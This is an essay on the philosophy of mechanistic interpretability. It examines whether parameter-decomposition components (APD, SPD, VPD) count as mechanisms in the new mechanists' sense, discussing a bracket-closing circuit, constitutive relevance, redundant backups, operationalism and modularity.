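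$$z_{t,s}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,(u_c\cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s),$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The outer factors are what the two pieces read, and the middle factor is how well their write directions match. If these are 2, 3 and 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent is active on "it". Bushnaq and colleagues describe the pair as a detector for "it" followed by such a verb. Here a mechanist gets two parts, their activities and an exact account of how they combine.

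For the rest of the network, the VPD paper adds organisation after the decomposition is finished. One method groups subcomponents into components. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the description most. Merging continues until only one group is left, and the method then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

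This grouping records which pieces the network needs at the same position in the text, but not how they affect one another. For example, an induction head uses attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Its query and key may never be important at the same position, so the procedure could leave them in separate components, even though neither does anything without the other.

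The other method is to draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are subcomponents at particular positions and the lines between them show influence. The influence of an earlier subcomponent $c'$ on a later one $c$ is

$$\operatorname{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}\,a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a$ is the value a subcomponent reads and $g$ is its causal importance. The derivative measures how fast the later subcomponent's reading changes with the earlier one's. The star means that the calculation blocks every route through other subcomponents, so only direct influence counts. If the derivative is 0.5 and the earlier subcomponent has a reading of 4 and a causal importance of 1, the attribution is 2.

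### How the model closes a bracket

VPD's account of how the language model predicts ">" after "< u , v" is the closest it comes to describing a mechanism in the mechanists' sense. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction while an adversary weakened the others, and found a set of 158. They then traced the strongest attributions between these subcomponents.

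1. In the second layer, attention carries information from "<" to "v". It does so partly through the pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent words in any text, and partly through a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and formatting. Eight value subcomponents act at "<", and three of these are fairly specific to angle brackets. At "v", one of the output subcomponents is active mainly when an angle bracket is still open.
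2. In the third layer, the information that has arrived at "v" helps to trigger a query that matches keys for opening brackets and quotation marks. Attention therefore goes to "<" again, this time because an opening symbol is there. Nine value subcomponents supply more detail about the symbol.
3. The neurons of the third and fourth layers then turn this information into a prediction. In each of the two layers, one subcomponent of the matrix leading out of the neurons strongly raises the probability of ">". The one in the third layer also feeds the neurons of the fourth, so the two work partly in sequence.

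Removing pieces from the original model supports this account.

| Removed from the model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" | 0.015 |
| The third layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" | 0.02 |
| The fourth layer's attention output subcomponents, except one | 0.498 |
| The subcomponent leading out of the third layer's neurons | 0.243 |
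| The subcomponent leading out of the fourth layer's neurons | 0.158 |

The model's other predictions also change in an informative way. Without the third layer's attention output, the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of a square one from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still favours some closing bracket, so this stage seems to matter for determining which kind. (The subcomponent spared in the fourth layer sets the typical size of the activations, and removing it ruins almost everything.)

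This account has a phenomenon, parts in definite places and an order of events. The parts are subcomponents, and the mechanism is the whole arrangement. Some of these subcomponents also belong to other mechanisms. For example, one subcomponent of the fourth layer's key matrix helps to carry information from "u" to "v" here. In the case study of "The princess lost", the same subcomponent helps to carry something associated with women from "princess" to "lost", which raises the probability of "her".

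### What the arrows leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues say that an attribution graph is not a computational graph. A computational graph specifies how to calculate each quantity from earlier ones, so anyone who has it can calculate the model's output. An attribution graph isn't enough to do this without the model. Goodfire calls it "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact.

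For example, suppose a later reading depends on two earlier readings, $a$ and $b$, and equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ in one network and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ in another. When $a=3$ and $b=1$, both derivatives equal 1 in both networks, so the attributions are 3 and 1 and the two graphs look the same. But when $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the later reading is 0 in the first network and 0.7 in the second. The graph leaves out the threshold, which determines how the two inputs combine.

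Machamer and colleagues would call the bracket account incomplete because they want every arrow to stand for a known activity, and many of these stand for a number. They call an account with gaps of this kind a mechanism sketch, and biologists often begin with one. The VPD paper takes a similar view of its own graphs, describing them as a useful basic picture of how information flows, with study of the nonlinear steps planned next.

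### Parts first, phenomena later

To find out how a bicycle brakes, you can remove its parts one at a time and check whether it still brakes. The parts that make a difference belong to the braking mechanism. This works if there are only a few, known phenomena to explain. A language model does far too many things to study this way, and researchers can't list most of them.

The case for defining mechanisms without reference to a task rests on this problem of scale. Researchers have the training data, which covers all the situations that shaped the network. They can record which pieces matter in each situation and treat the pieces that matter in the same situations as one mechanism, without naming a task beforehand. Sharkey described this to Filan as finding structure first and asking questions later. He compared it to the use of big data in other sciences and thinks it can reveal things nobody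 was looking for.

Williams and colleagues recommend an order closer to the mechanists' usual one, which begins with a phenomenon, and add that studying behaviour remains useful afterwards. For example, researchers can narrow down which procedure a model might be using by mapping its unexpected behaviour in unusual cases and how it breaks down. In one such observation from the bracket study, the model also predicts ">" directly after "u", with a probability of 0.119, but not after the comma. It evidently doesn't need the comma to close the bracket, which is consistent with the general-purpose queries in the second layer.

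A mechanist can also object that without a phenomenon to explain, a piece has an operation but no role. The shared key subcomponent is important at almost every word, and its operation is to help direct attention to the previous word. Whether it helps choose a pronoun or close a bracket depends on which prediction we are trying to explain. The criterion's only phenomenon is everything the network does, and the mechanism for that would be the whole network.

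In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues choose a phenomenon when they use VPD to explain something. During training, the importance values have to preserve the model's probabilities for all possible next words at every position. For the pronoun study, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importance values that only had to preserve the prediction of "her" after "lost". The choice of phenomenon therefore determined which subcomponents belonged to the circuit, but not how the network was divided into subcomponents.

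This division of labour is sensible. An anatomist can similarly identify the heart's valves before anyone asks what makes the sound of a heartbeat. But the approach relies on the boundaries being right for phenomena that nobody has chosen yet, and the targeted method, tPD, sometimes produces different boundaries for different targets.

### One layer of description

New mechanists expect the parts of a mechanism to have mechanisms of their own. VPD's results have only two levels, subcomponents and groups of subcomponents, and each subcomponent belongs to exactly one group. But the merging procedure passes through every degree of coarseness, from thousands of groups to a single one, so researchers could keep the whole sequence and treat it as a hierarchy instead of using $\alpha$ to select one stage.

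But a small group is at a lower level than a large one, in the mechanists' sense, only if what it does contributes to what the large group does. Merging pieces because the network needs them on the same occasions doesn't show this. One component in the bracket study combines a subcomponent from the second layer's value matrix with two from the third layer's, and all three respond mainly to opening angle brackets. They seem to do similar work rather than form successive steps of a smaller mechanism.

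The bracket circuit is a better candidate for a higher level. Its pieces help close the bracket, and closing brackets presumably contributes to something larger, such as writing a valid web page. But the grouping procedure is unlikely to give this circuit its own component, because some of its pieces act at different positions and others are in use almost everywhere. The most extreme example is the pair that directs attention to recent words, whose query subcomponent is important at 96.7 per cent of positions and whose key subcomponent is important at 99.8 per cent.

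### Components as working parts

These results suggest that VPD's components are parts of mechanisms, and that the mechanisms are circuits such as the one for closing brackets. On this reading, one part can belong to several mechanisms, as the shared key subcomponent does. This also fits parameter faithfulness, since shared parts can add up to the network's weights even when the mechanisms that share them can't.

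Some of the earlier results fit this reading less well. In the toy network that computes a hundred functions, each APD component typically handled one function from input to output, which makes it a small mechanism. But if SPD was right to leave the outgoing matrix whole, each function needs one component of its own and one shared component, so the components are parts of mechanisms. In that case, APD's components looked like whole mechanisms only because APD had split the shared component among them.

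If a parameter component is only one part of a mechanism, then components with the right properties can't be claimed to be a network's mechanisms, and many of the examples called "ground truth mechanisms" need another name. A decomposition could meet all four requirements and still leave every mechanism in the network undescribed, unless a requirement about organisation were added. Minimality would count the parts that an input uses, not the mechanisms. The definition could also no longer be task-free, because a circuit is always a circuit for something, and we would have to decide which phenomena to explain before we could count a network's mechanisms.

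Their research programme would lose much less. Bushnaq and colleagues already write that they want to understand networks' computational graphs, which consist of parts and their connections. They also loosely describe a network's mechanisms as what it uses to get from its input to its output, which covers both parts and wholes. They would still have a rule for choosing parts in a system that nobody designed. Franklin-Hall complained that the mechanists had no adequate rule of this kind even for the systems they knew best.

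## Does removing a component without effect show that it is irrelevant?

If parameter components are working parts, researchers still have to decide which of them belong to the mechanism for a given output. They exclude a component if they can remove it, wholly or partly and together with any other unneeded components, without changing the output. But a part can be doing work even if removing it has no effect. Either kidney can keep the concentration of the blood steady by itself, so removing one usually has no visible effect, even though both were working before the operation.

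### Changing the part and changing the whole

Mutual manipulability, the best-known test of constitutive relevance, comes from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part passes if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The worm fails to back away if experimenters remove a certain touch-sensitive neuron, and that neuron fires when they touch the head and the worm backs away.

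Craver also proposed that a part is irrelevant if changing it does not affect the behavior of the whole and changing that behavior does not affect the part. If only one of these changes has an effect, the rule does not settle whether the part is relevant. For example, removing a single kidney has no effect, but that kidney responds when the body has more or less water to get rid of.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver sometimes infers that a component is irrelevant solely because removing it has no effect. Blood flow in the brain rises while people perform mental tasks, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing the tasks. Craver concludes that the rise is not part of the mechanism. The same argument would exclude a kidney from the mechanism that filters blood, because the body can manage with one.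 To tell the two cases apart, one has to test the component when other parts are missing too, since a kidney becomes indispensable once the other is gone.

### What to watch when the input changes

Causal importance covers the first half of Craver's test because it measures how far one can scale a subcomponent down without changing the output. For the second half, researchers can change the network's behaviour by changing its input, and then observe the component's activity. Only the activity can change, since a component's weights are the same for every input.

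They could watch causal importance itself, and see for example that a subcomponent matters at the start of emoticons and almost nowhere else. But causal importance is a prediction about removal, so this only repeats the first half of the test on more inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also use a more local measure, the subcomponent activation:

$$a_c=\lVert U_c\rVert\,(V_c\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the vector arriving at the matrix, $V_c$ is the direction the subcomponent reads, and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. The absolute value of $a_c$ is the length of the vector the subcomponent writes, whether or not anything later in the network uses it, so measuring $a_c$ is much closer to recording from a neuron.

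Interference from superposition leaves many subcomponents active but unimportant. A component may also be active but unimportant because another component performs the same function. Craver's test would leave both cases undecided, whereas VPD classifies the component as unneeded in both.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The main objection to mutual manipulability concerns its second half. Craver explained "changing" using James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way.

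Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. A touch affects the leaf and the cells at once, rather than affecting the cells by folding the leaf. So does every other cause of the folding, because the leaf can't move unless something in the cells changes. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. If mutual manipulability through ideal interventions is necessary for relevance, then no part is relevant to anything. If it is only sufficient, as Craver and colleagues insist, the test avoids this absurdity but can never establish that a part is relevant.

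Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to use the defect as evidence that the cells' activity constitutes the folding. If every known cause of the folding also affects the cells, constitution is the best explanation. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later version, the No De-Coupling account, which also infers constitution when the whole cannot be separated from its parts.

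This proposal is little help in choosing components. With a fixed architecture, a network's overall function can change only if some of its weights change. That is true however the weights are divided, so it gives no reason to prefer $A$ and $B$ to the rows of $W$.

The objection doesn't affect causal importance. Removing a component and measuring the output is an ordinary causal experiment, because the component acts before the output appears. Changing the input and recording a subcomponent's activation is one too.

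### The revised test

Craver and colleagues now describe experiments on worms in the same way. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, such as a touch, to an output, such as backward movement. A part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the two, and they call this a kind of causal mediation. Bushnaq and colleagues use almost the same words in the SPD paper, where they present their method as a way of finding good causal mediators. The revised test has three experiments, each with a counterpart in networks.

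| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Block the part, start the process and observe the end | Remove the neuron and touch the head | Ablate a subcomponent and compare the outputs |
| Stimulate the part and observe the end | Pass a current into the neuron | Drive a subcomponent on an input that normally leaves it idle |
| Start the process and record the part and the end | Touch the head and record the neuron as the worm reverses | Run the input and measure the subcomponent's activation |

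The resulting firing patterns must also match. If a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts, making it fire steadily 80 times a second tests a different activity, even if the worm moves.

VPD's training covers only the first row. Vigouroux and Sharkey came close to the second row when they swapped write directions, because a numpy prompt then drove a signal in the pandas directions. Their rescaling kept that signal's strength near its usual range, much as the matching condition requires.

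Removal has an advantage over recording and stimulation when a part never changes. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that connects the pedals. Pedalling is useless without it, but it does nothing different when someone pedals, and stimulating it can't drive the bicycle. Craver and colleagues still count it as a part, which is one reason they offer their test only as a sufficient condition. Biases play a similar role in networks. The constant in $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ is $-1$ for every input, so recording it reveals nothing, but removing it can change the output.

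Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test turns constitutive relevance into ordinary causation, although Craver had set out to describe a different relation. This does not undermine parameter decomposition, because its developers never claimed to have found a non-causal relation. Baumgartner and Casini also object that a part that fails the revised test may still be relevant, so the test can never show that a part is irrelevant. This objection matters more because minimality depends on judging parts irrelevant. At an average position in a text, VPD classes about 9,767 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use as unneeded.

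### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a left component and a right component each contribute 1 on some input, and the network caps their total at 1. If $m_L$ and $m_R$ are the strengths at which we keep them, the output is

$$y=\min(1,\;m_L+m_R).$$

The intact network outputs 1. Removing either the left or the right component leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. There are four ways to label the two components as needed or unneeded.

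| Left | Right | Lowest output after removing unneeded components | Passes every removal test? | Components counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needed | needed | 1 | yes | 2 |
| needed | unneeded | 1 | yes | 1 |
| unneeded | needed | 1 | yes | 1 |
| unneeded | unneeded | 0 | no | 0 |

The second and third rows satisfy minimality equally well, so a decomposition that meets the criterion includes one component and arbitrarily leaves out the other. A mechanist can count both, just as a physician counts both kidneys even though a person can live with one.

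Mechanistic faithfulness doesn't help, because it concerns only the removal of unneeded components and never requires removing a needed one from the intact network. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) write that if a subcomponent has causal importance 1, removing it should affect the output. In the second row, removing the left component has no effect even though its importance is 1, and none of VPD's losses penalises this.

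Fractional importance values complicate the choice. In this example, any two values that add up to 1 pass the removal tests, so the choice between them depends on the exponent $p$ in the importance penalty. At $p=2$, marking both components as half needed gives a penalty of 0.5, while marking one as fully needed gives 1. At $p=1$, every such pair has the same penalty, and below 1 the penalty is lowest when only one component is marked. Vigouroux and Sharkey lowered $p$ from 2 to 1 while training on the numpy and pandas prompts. The penalty would therefore be lower at first when two redundant components share the credit, but by the end it would be the same however the credit is divided.

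VPD's frequency penalty can break the tie between the two components. Each further use of a component adds more to the penalty than the last, so the penalty is lower when the credit goes to whichever component is needed less often elsewhere, regardless of how much either contributes here.

Redundancy can involve more than two components. If 100 components each contribute 1 and the network caps the total at 60, the criterion includes 60 of them in the mechanism and leaves out the other 40, and there are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose the 60. All 100 contribute, and removing any one has no effect only because the total is well above the cap.

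The decomposition can still be right about the intact network's output, and explanations of different inputs still combine correctly. But it can mislead someone who uses it to change the network. An engineer who deletes the listed component to erase a fact may find that the network still produces the fact through the other component.

### Self-repair and dependence

Researchers have long known that neural networks tolerate damage. As Millière and Buckner recount, early connectionist researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, which they called graceful degradation. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the heads that normally do the job are removed. The following year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another could compensate,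 which they named the Hydra effect.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite such self-repair as a reason why causal importance differs from the causal dependence that David Lewis analysed in 1973. Roughly, an output depends on a component in Lewis's sense if the output would have been different without it. They write that in a network that repairs itself, a component may be causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it. Lewis's notion alone would also miss the role of redundant components, since in the capped example the output depends on the pair but on neither component individually.

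A backup that waits for a failure differs from a second kidney. Suppose the right component contributes only what the left one fails to supply:

$$y=m_L+m_R\,(1-m_L).$$

On the intact run, the left component contributes 1 and the right one contributes nothing. We can still label the right component as needed and the left as unneeded. This labeling passes every removal test, because with $m_R=1$ the output is 1 whatever we do to the left component. The requirements therefore allow an explanation that attributes the output to a component that contributed nothing to it.

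Recording activations would expose the mistake, since only the left component is active. With two kidneys, recording would show that both are active. The second half of Craver's test therefore provides information that removal does not. But it cannot replace removal, because an active component may be producing only interference.

### Looking for hidden backups

Vigouroux and Sharkey regard redundancy as an unsolved problem for all current parameter decomposition methods. They expect it in transformers wherever several mechanisms feed the same softmax. If the right answer and its only rival both start with a score of 0, and two mechanisms each add 10 to the right answer's score, removing either mechanism barely changes the right answer's probability, but removing both lowers it to one half. The problem may be worse for their targeted method, tPD, because its catch-all component absorbs whatever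 is not needed for the decomposition on the target inputs.

If a subcomponent has a hidden backup, removing it should do more harm in the bare circuit, which contains only the active subcomponents, than in the full model, which still has the backup. In the capped example, removing the left component from the full network changes nothing, but removing it from a circuit that lacks the right one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked for such backups by flagging any subcomponent whose removal raised the divergence from the original output by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

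To see whether the check works, they built a small transformer that was sure to contain backups. It receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers, and during training they switched each one off at random 40 per cent of the time, but never both at once. The network therefore had to learn to copy the number with either layer alone. Both routes use the same final matrix, which has no backup.

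The check flagged many attention subcomponents in this network, so tPD had missed much of the redundant machinery. In the CSS decomposition, the check gave preliminary evidence that tPD had missed some backups. In the numpy and pandas decomposition of the 12-block model, tPD seems to have captured everything relevant.

The check applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents, because the backup has to compensate almost completely. If removing a subcomponent noticeably harms the full model, the two divergences are no longer comparable, and for numpy the harm was often greater in the full model than in the circuit. Finding no backups with this check is therefore weak evidence that there are none. For numpy and pandas, the erasure experiment is better evidence. The model lost the completions even though the catch-all stayed in place, and a working backup in the catch-all would have preserved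 them.

### Counting every sufficient set

John Mackie's account of causes allows for backups. He proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Each kidney is an INUS condition for regulating the blood. The left kidney can't do this alone, but it can together with its blood supply and the rest of the urinary system. That set of parts would fail without the left kidney, but the set itself is unnecessary because another set with the right kidney would also work.

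Couch and Harbecke have applied this analysis to the parts of mechanisms. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing and think it may help with redundancy, though nobody has yet combined it with their account of what happens on a particular occasion. A common condition on constitutive relevance, which Baumgartner and Gebharter take from Craver, also allows backups to count as relevant, since it excludes only parts that make no difference under any circumstances.

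The same idea would work for parameter components. Under mechanistic faithfulness, a set of components is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever happens to the components outside it. We could call a component relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed. In the capped example, the left and right components are each such a set on their own, so both are relevant. Components that cancel would still count as relevant, because every sufficient set must include them all. On each input, VPD looks for one sufficient set, whereas applying this definition would require finding all of them.

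Ten independent pairs of redundant components give 1,024 such sets, each with one component from every pair, though only 20 components are involved. Researchers wouldn't have to list the sets to find these components. They could decompose the network once, remove the ten components marked as needed, and decompose it again, which should reveal the other ten. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that Craver's original test already assumes that experimenters prevent other parts from compensating.

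Researchers would have to keep any component that both members of a pair rely on, such as the final matrix in the copying network, because removing it would destroy the output. The second decomposition would also reveal backups that were idle in the intact network. These backups matter to anyone who wants to erase a fact, but they did not help produce the original output.

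## Is the criterion a definition, or a test that a network could fail?

When researchers find a backup that a decomposition left out, they say that the decomposition missed something. This complaint makes sense only if "mechanism" means something in the network that a decomposition can fail to find, rather than just a component with the right properties. The papers on parameter decomposition use the word in both senses.

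### From a definition to strong candidates

In their introduction, Braun and colleagues write as if mechanisms exist to be discovered. They say it is unclear how to divide a network into mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist", and they object that dividing it into neurons does not follow its natural divisions. On this view, finding components with the three properties would justify claiming to have identified the mechanisms, but that claim could be false. In their appendix, however, they think it "reasonable to define" a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour, per data point, over the training data. This definition might be unhelpful, but no experiment could show that the components it picks out are not mechanisms.

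The SPD paper states that components with the three properties comprise the mechanisms, which reads like that appendix. But the properties can conflict, so in practice Bushnaq and colleagues choose the components with the lowest total loss. Suppose one decomposition has an error of 0.10 and uses three components per input, while another has an error of 0.02 and uses five. If each component adds 0.05 to the loss, the totals are 0.25 and 0.27, so they would choose the first decomposition. If each adds 0.03, the totals are 0.19 and 0.17, so they would choose the second.

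The definition can be read in two ways. If components must be fully faithful, minimal and simple, the language models studied so far may have no mechanisms, since every decomposition of them involves some error. If a decomposition only has to score at least as well overall as any other, every network has mechanisms, even one with random weights, because some decomposition always meets that condition.

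With the phrase "strong candidates", the VPD paper again describes mechanisms as something to discover. One of its captions also describes components as optimised to approximate the model's mechanisms, which implies that the components and the mechanisms are different things. A footnote repeats the doubt in Braun and colleagues' introduction about whether mechanisms exist outside toy networks. But three months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey listed four requirements that a decomposition "must satisfy" and called the results mechanisms without qualification. So researchers have not moved steadily from treating the criterion as a definition to treating it as a hypothesis.

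### Does every procedure define its own concept?

In 1927 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view now called operationalism. He had practical reasons to think about how measurement gives scientific terms their meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones.

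Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. He concluded that length measured in these two ways is strictly two concepts, which should have two names. He thought scientists could keep one name for convenience, as long as both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

There are also several procedures for parameter decomposition. Besides the methods built on APD, there is local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), described in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025).

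| Method | What the pieces have to reproduce | How the method decides which pieces an input uses |
|---|---|---|
| APD | the weights, and the network's output | estimates from gradients and keeps the top few |
| SPD | the weights, and the network's output | predicts importance and tests it with random removals |
| VPD | the weights, and the network's output | predicts importance and tests it with random and worst-case removals |
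| ASPD | the output of a single matrix | checks which activation features are present |
| L3D | gradients for individual inputs | looks for a few directions that account for each gradient |

On Bridgman's view, these would be five concepts. The L3D paper happens to follow his rule about names, because it calls its directions "subnetworks".

APD and SPD fail his test for sharing a name. They agree about the five-feature toy model, but in the model with a hundred functions, APD split the outgoing matrix and SPD left it whole. Bushnaq and colleagues called APD's answer incorrect rather than concluding that there are two kinds of mechanism. As the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, a strict operationalist can't criticise a procedure this way, because a procedure that defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it.

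Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts endlessly, when science aims at a simple and unified account. Bridgman wanted to specify every detail of a procedure, down to how to jump onto a moving streetcar with a measuring stick. The problem would be especially bad for VPD, because its loss has five terms, each with an adjustable weight, and every new setting of the weights would define another kind of mechanism.

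A defender could say that the criterion defines mechanisms and that the training methods only measure, with varying accuracy, how well components meet it. On that view, APD went wrong by failing to find the components that best meet the criterion. But the criterion has also changed, gaining a fourth requirement and a penalty on frequent use, and its developers regard these changes as improvements, so they must be judging it by some further standard. The VPD paper names one, the length of a description of the computation, and describes the length of a description of the weights as a proxy for it.

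### Replacing a vague word with a better one

The criterion can be understood more generously as what Rudolf Carnap called an explication. In a 1950 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes explication as transforming a more or less inexact concept into an exact one. The new concept needn't cover all the same cases. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the revised concept of fish was more useful to them. Carnap judged an explication by four standards, all matters of degree, which are listed in *D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him.

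**Exactness** is the criterion's main strength. Anyone can compute whether components add up to the original weights, but deciding whether they are "organised so as to be responsible for a phenomenon" takes much more judgement. Carnap required only that the new concept be more precise than the old one, so the criterion can meet this requirement even though researchers still have to choose $\alpha$, the inputs and the degree of robustness.

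**Similarity** to the old concept is more doubtful. Components are parts that make a difference to what the system does, like the parts of a heart. But Braun and colleagues count a linear map in $d$ dimensions as one component, even if the network uses it to pass on dozens of unrelated things. Few people would call a building's entire wiring one mechanism because every appliance depends on it.

Carnap would allow such differences if the new concept were **fruitful**. Braun and colleagues use it to define a feature, a central term of interpretability on which researchers have never agreed. They consider three older definitions:

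- A feature is any function of the input. This would include "cat or car", which nobody regards as a basic concept.
- A feature is a property that people can interpret. This excludes concepts that people don't yet have.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This explains something in one network by appeal to another network.

They propose instead that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A "cat or car" feature would then exist only in a network with a mechanism for that combination. The proposal is attractive, but it makes features only as well defined as mechanisms. If two runs of a method find different components, they will also find different features. The experiment that swapped the completions for numpy and pandas is better evidence of fruitfulness, since the components let researchers make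 a change they could predict.

Carnap ranked **simplicity** last and used it only to choose between concepts that do equally well on his other standards. APD trains with three losses, SPD with four and VPD with five. Under his ranking, the extra losses are acceptable if they make the concept more fruitful.

Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Someone who asks whether networks have mechanisms, as hearts do, may not care whether the networks have components with a low total loss. Carnap replied that such questions often arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once we state them precisely. That reply is weaker for mechanisms, because the new mechanists had already worked out what the word means in biology.

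An explication can't be correct or incorrect, and one word can have several, each for its own purpose. This view fits the SPD paper's phrase "we say that they comprise" well, but not talk of ground truth.

### Evidence for something else

Psychologists faced a similar choice. The behaviourist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but he did not deny that hunger was a feeling. A sick rat may go a day without food and still not want any, and we can recognise this as an error in the measure only if "hungry" means more than "unfed". Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the name "construct validation" to showing that a test measures an attribute that no procedure defines. The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that many psychologists used operational definitions as partial and temporary specifications of what they were studying.

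An operational definition can mislead, as Lavoisier's definition of a chemical element shows. He defined an element as a substance that nobody had yet broken down further, and his 1789 list of elements included lime. Chemists now say that lime was never an element, even though it met his definition until Humphry Davy isolated calcium from it in 1808.

Rank-one subcomponents are in a similar position to lime. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of theirs combined unrelated circuits, even though the subcomponents already met the requirements as the method then measured them. Their suspicion made sense because they treated the requirements as a fallible guide to mechanisms.

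This reading fits the researchers' practice best. They rerun a decomposition, attack it with an adversary, apply it to hand-built networks and edit the pieces. These would be odd ways to check a definition. But the researchers still have to explain what the components are evidence for, which the VPD paper avoids by disclaiming any strong presupposition. A modest answer would be that they are looking for parts that can be altered with predictable effects, including effects that training didn't optimise for. The numpy swap would then be evidence for the components it used. Poor agreement between runs would be a reason not to treat either run's components as the only correct ones.

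### Do all networks have separable parts?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also think the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data. Parameter decomposition also assumes that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise, Bushnaq and colleagues say, the network would not be modular and nobody could divide it into separate functional units. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* similarly assumes that many directions in parameter space play no part in processing a given input.

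Philosophers of biology usually discuss modularity in terms that go back to Herbert Simon's 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. One of Simon's examples is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven at first, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. One can study each room on its own over a few minutes, but over a day the other rooms matter too, though only through their average temperatures. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, and he thought most complex systems in nature are like this.

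Simon's notion concerns how strongly parts interact, whereas VPD's assumption concerns how often a network uses them, so a network can be ideally modular in Simon's sense and still fail VPD's assumption. Suppose a network consists of two halves that share no weights, each with total rank 2, and every input needs both halves. Simon would see two perfectly separate systems. But with 1,024 components and $\alpha=5$, describing the halves separately takes $2\times10+5\times4=40$ bits per input, and describing them together takes $10+5\times4=30$, so the criterion returns a single component.

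William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned near-decomposability into an account of how research proceeds. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), they describe scientists who assume that a system comes apart and look for the part responsible for each activity. The study of fermentation illustrates the possible outcomes:

- **Simple localisation** assigns the entire activity to one part. In 1897, Eduard Buchner attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, which he called zymase.
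- **Complex localisation** divides the activity among several parts. Biochemists later found that fermentation is a series of reactions with a different enzyme for each.
- In an **integrated system**, the parts depend on one another so much that their organisation matters as much as what each one does. The later reactions of fermentation restore molecules that the earlier ones use up, so the series doesn't run simply from start to finish.

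The vector that Braun and colleagues imagine for the fact that the sky is blue would be a simple localisation, while the circuit that closes an angle bracket is a complex one. Bechtel and Richardson stress that the assumption behind localisation can be false. They discussed the neural networks of their time as systems in which assigning separate jobs to separate parts might not work.

Chindemi and Grewe (2026) give some reason to take that possibility seriously in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*. They point out that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, rewards good outputs and doesn't require the weights to be organised for selective reuse. Recognising objects and predicting motion may depend on overlapping weights, in which case changing one ability would affect the other. They call this weight entanglement and compare it to an electric motor in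 which every part contributes to every function, so no worn part can be replaced on its own.

Overlap alone does not rule out parameter decomposition, because components can share weights and still sum to the network's original weights. Chindemi and Grewe also accept useful sharing, but they want each function to remain linked to an identifiable set of parameters across contexts, so that ablating the set impairs that function and leaves unrelated ones mostly intact. VPD searches trained networks for something close to this. Chindemi and Grewe doubt that ordinary training provides it, and they propose building networks from separately addressable pieces, the smallest of which have rank one. Braun and colleagues also see designing more decomposable networks as one of two ways forward.

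### What failure would look like

Training produces a set of components for any network, so getting one is not evidence that the network is modular. The evidence has to come from how faithful, minimal and simple the set is. If a network has no separable parts, it might need most of its components on most inputs, grouping might merge them into a few components of very high rank, or the components marked as needed might reproduce the output badly.

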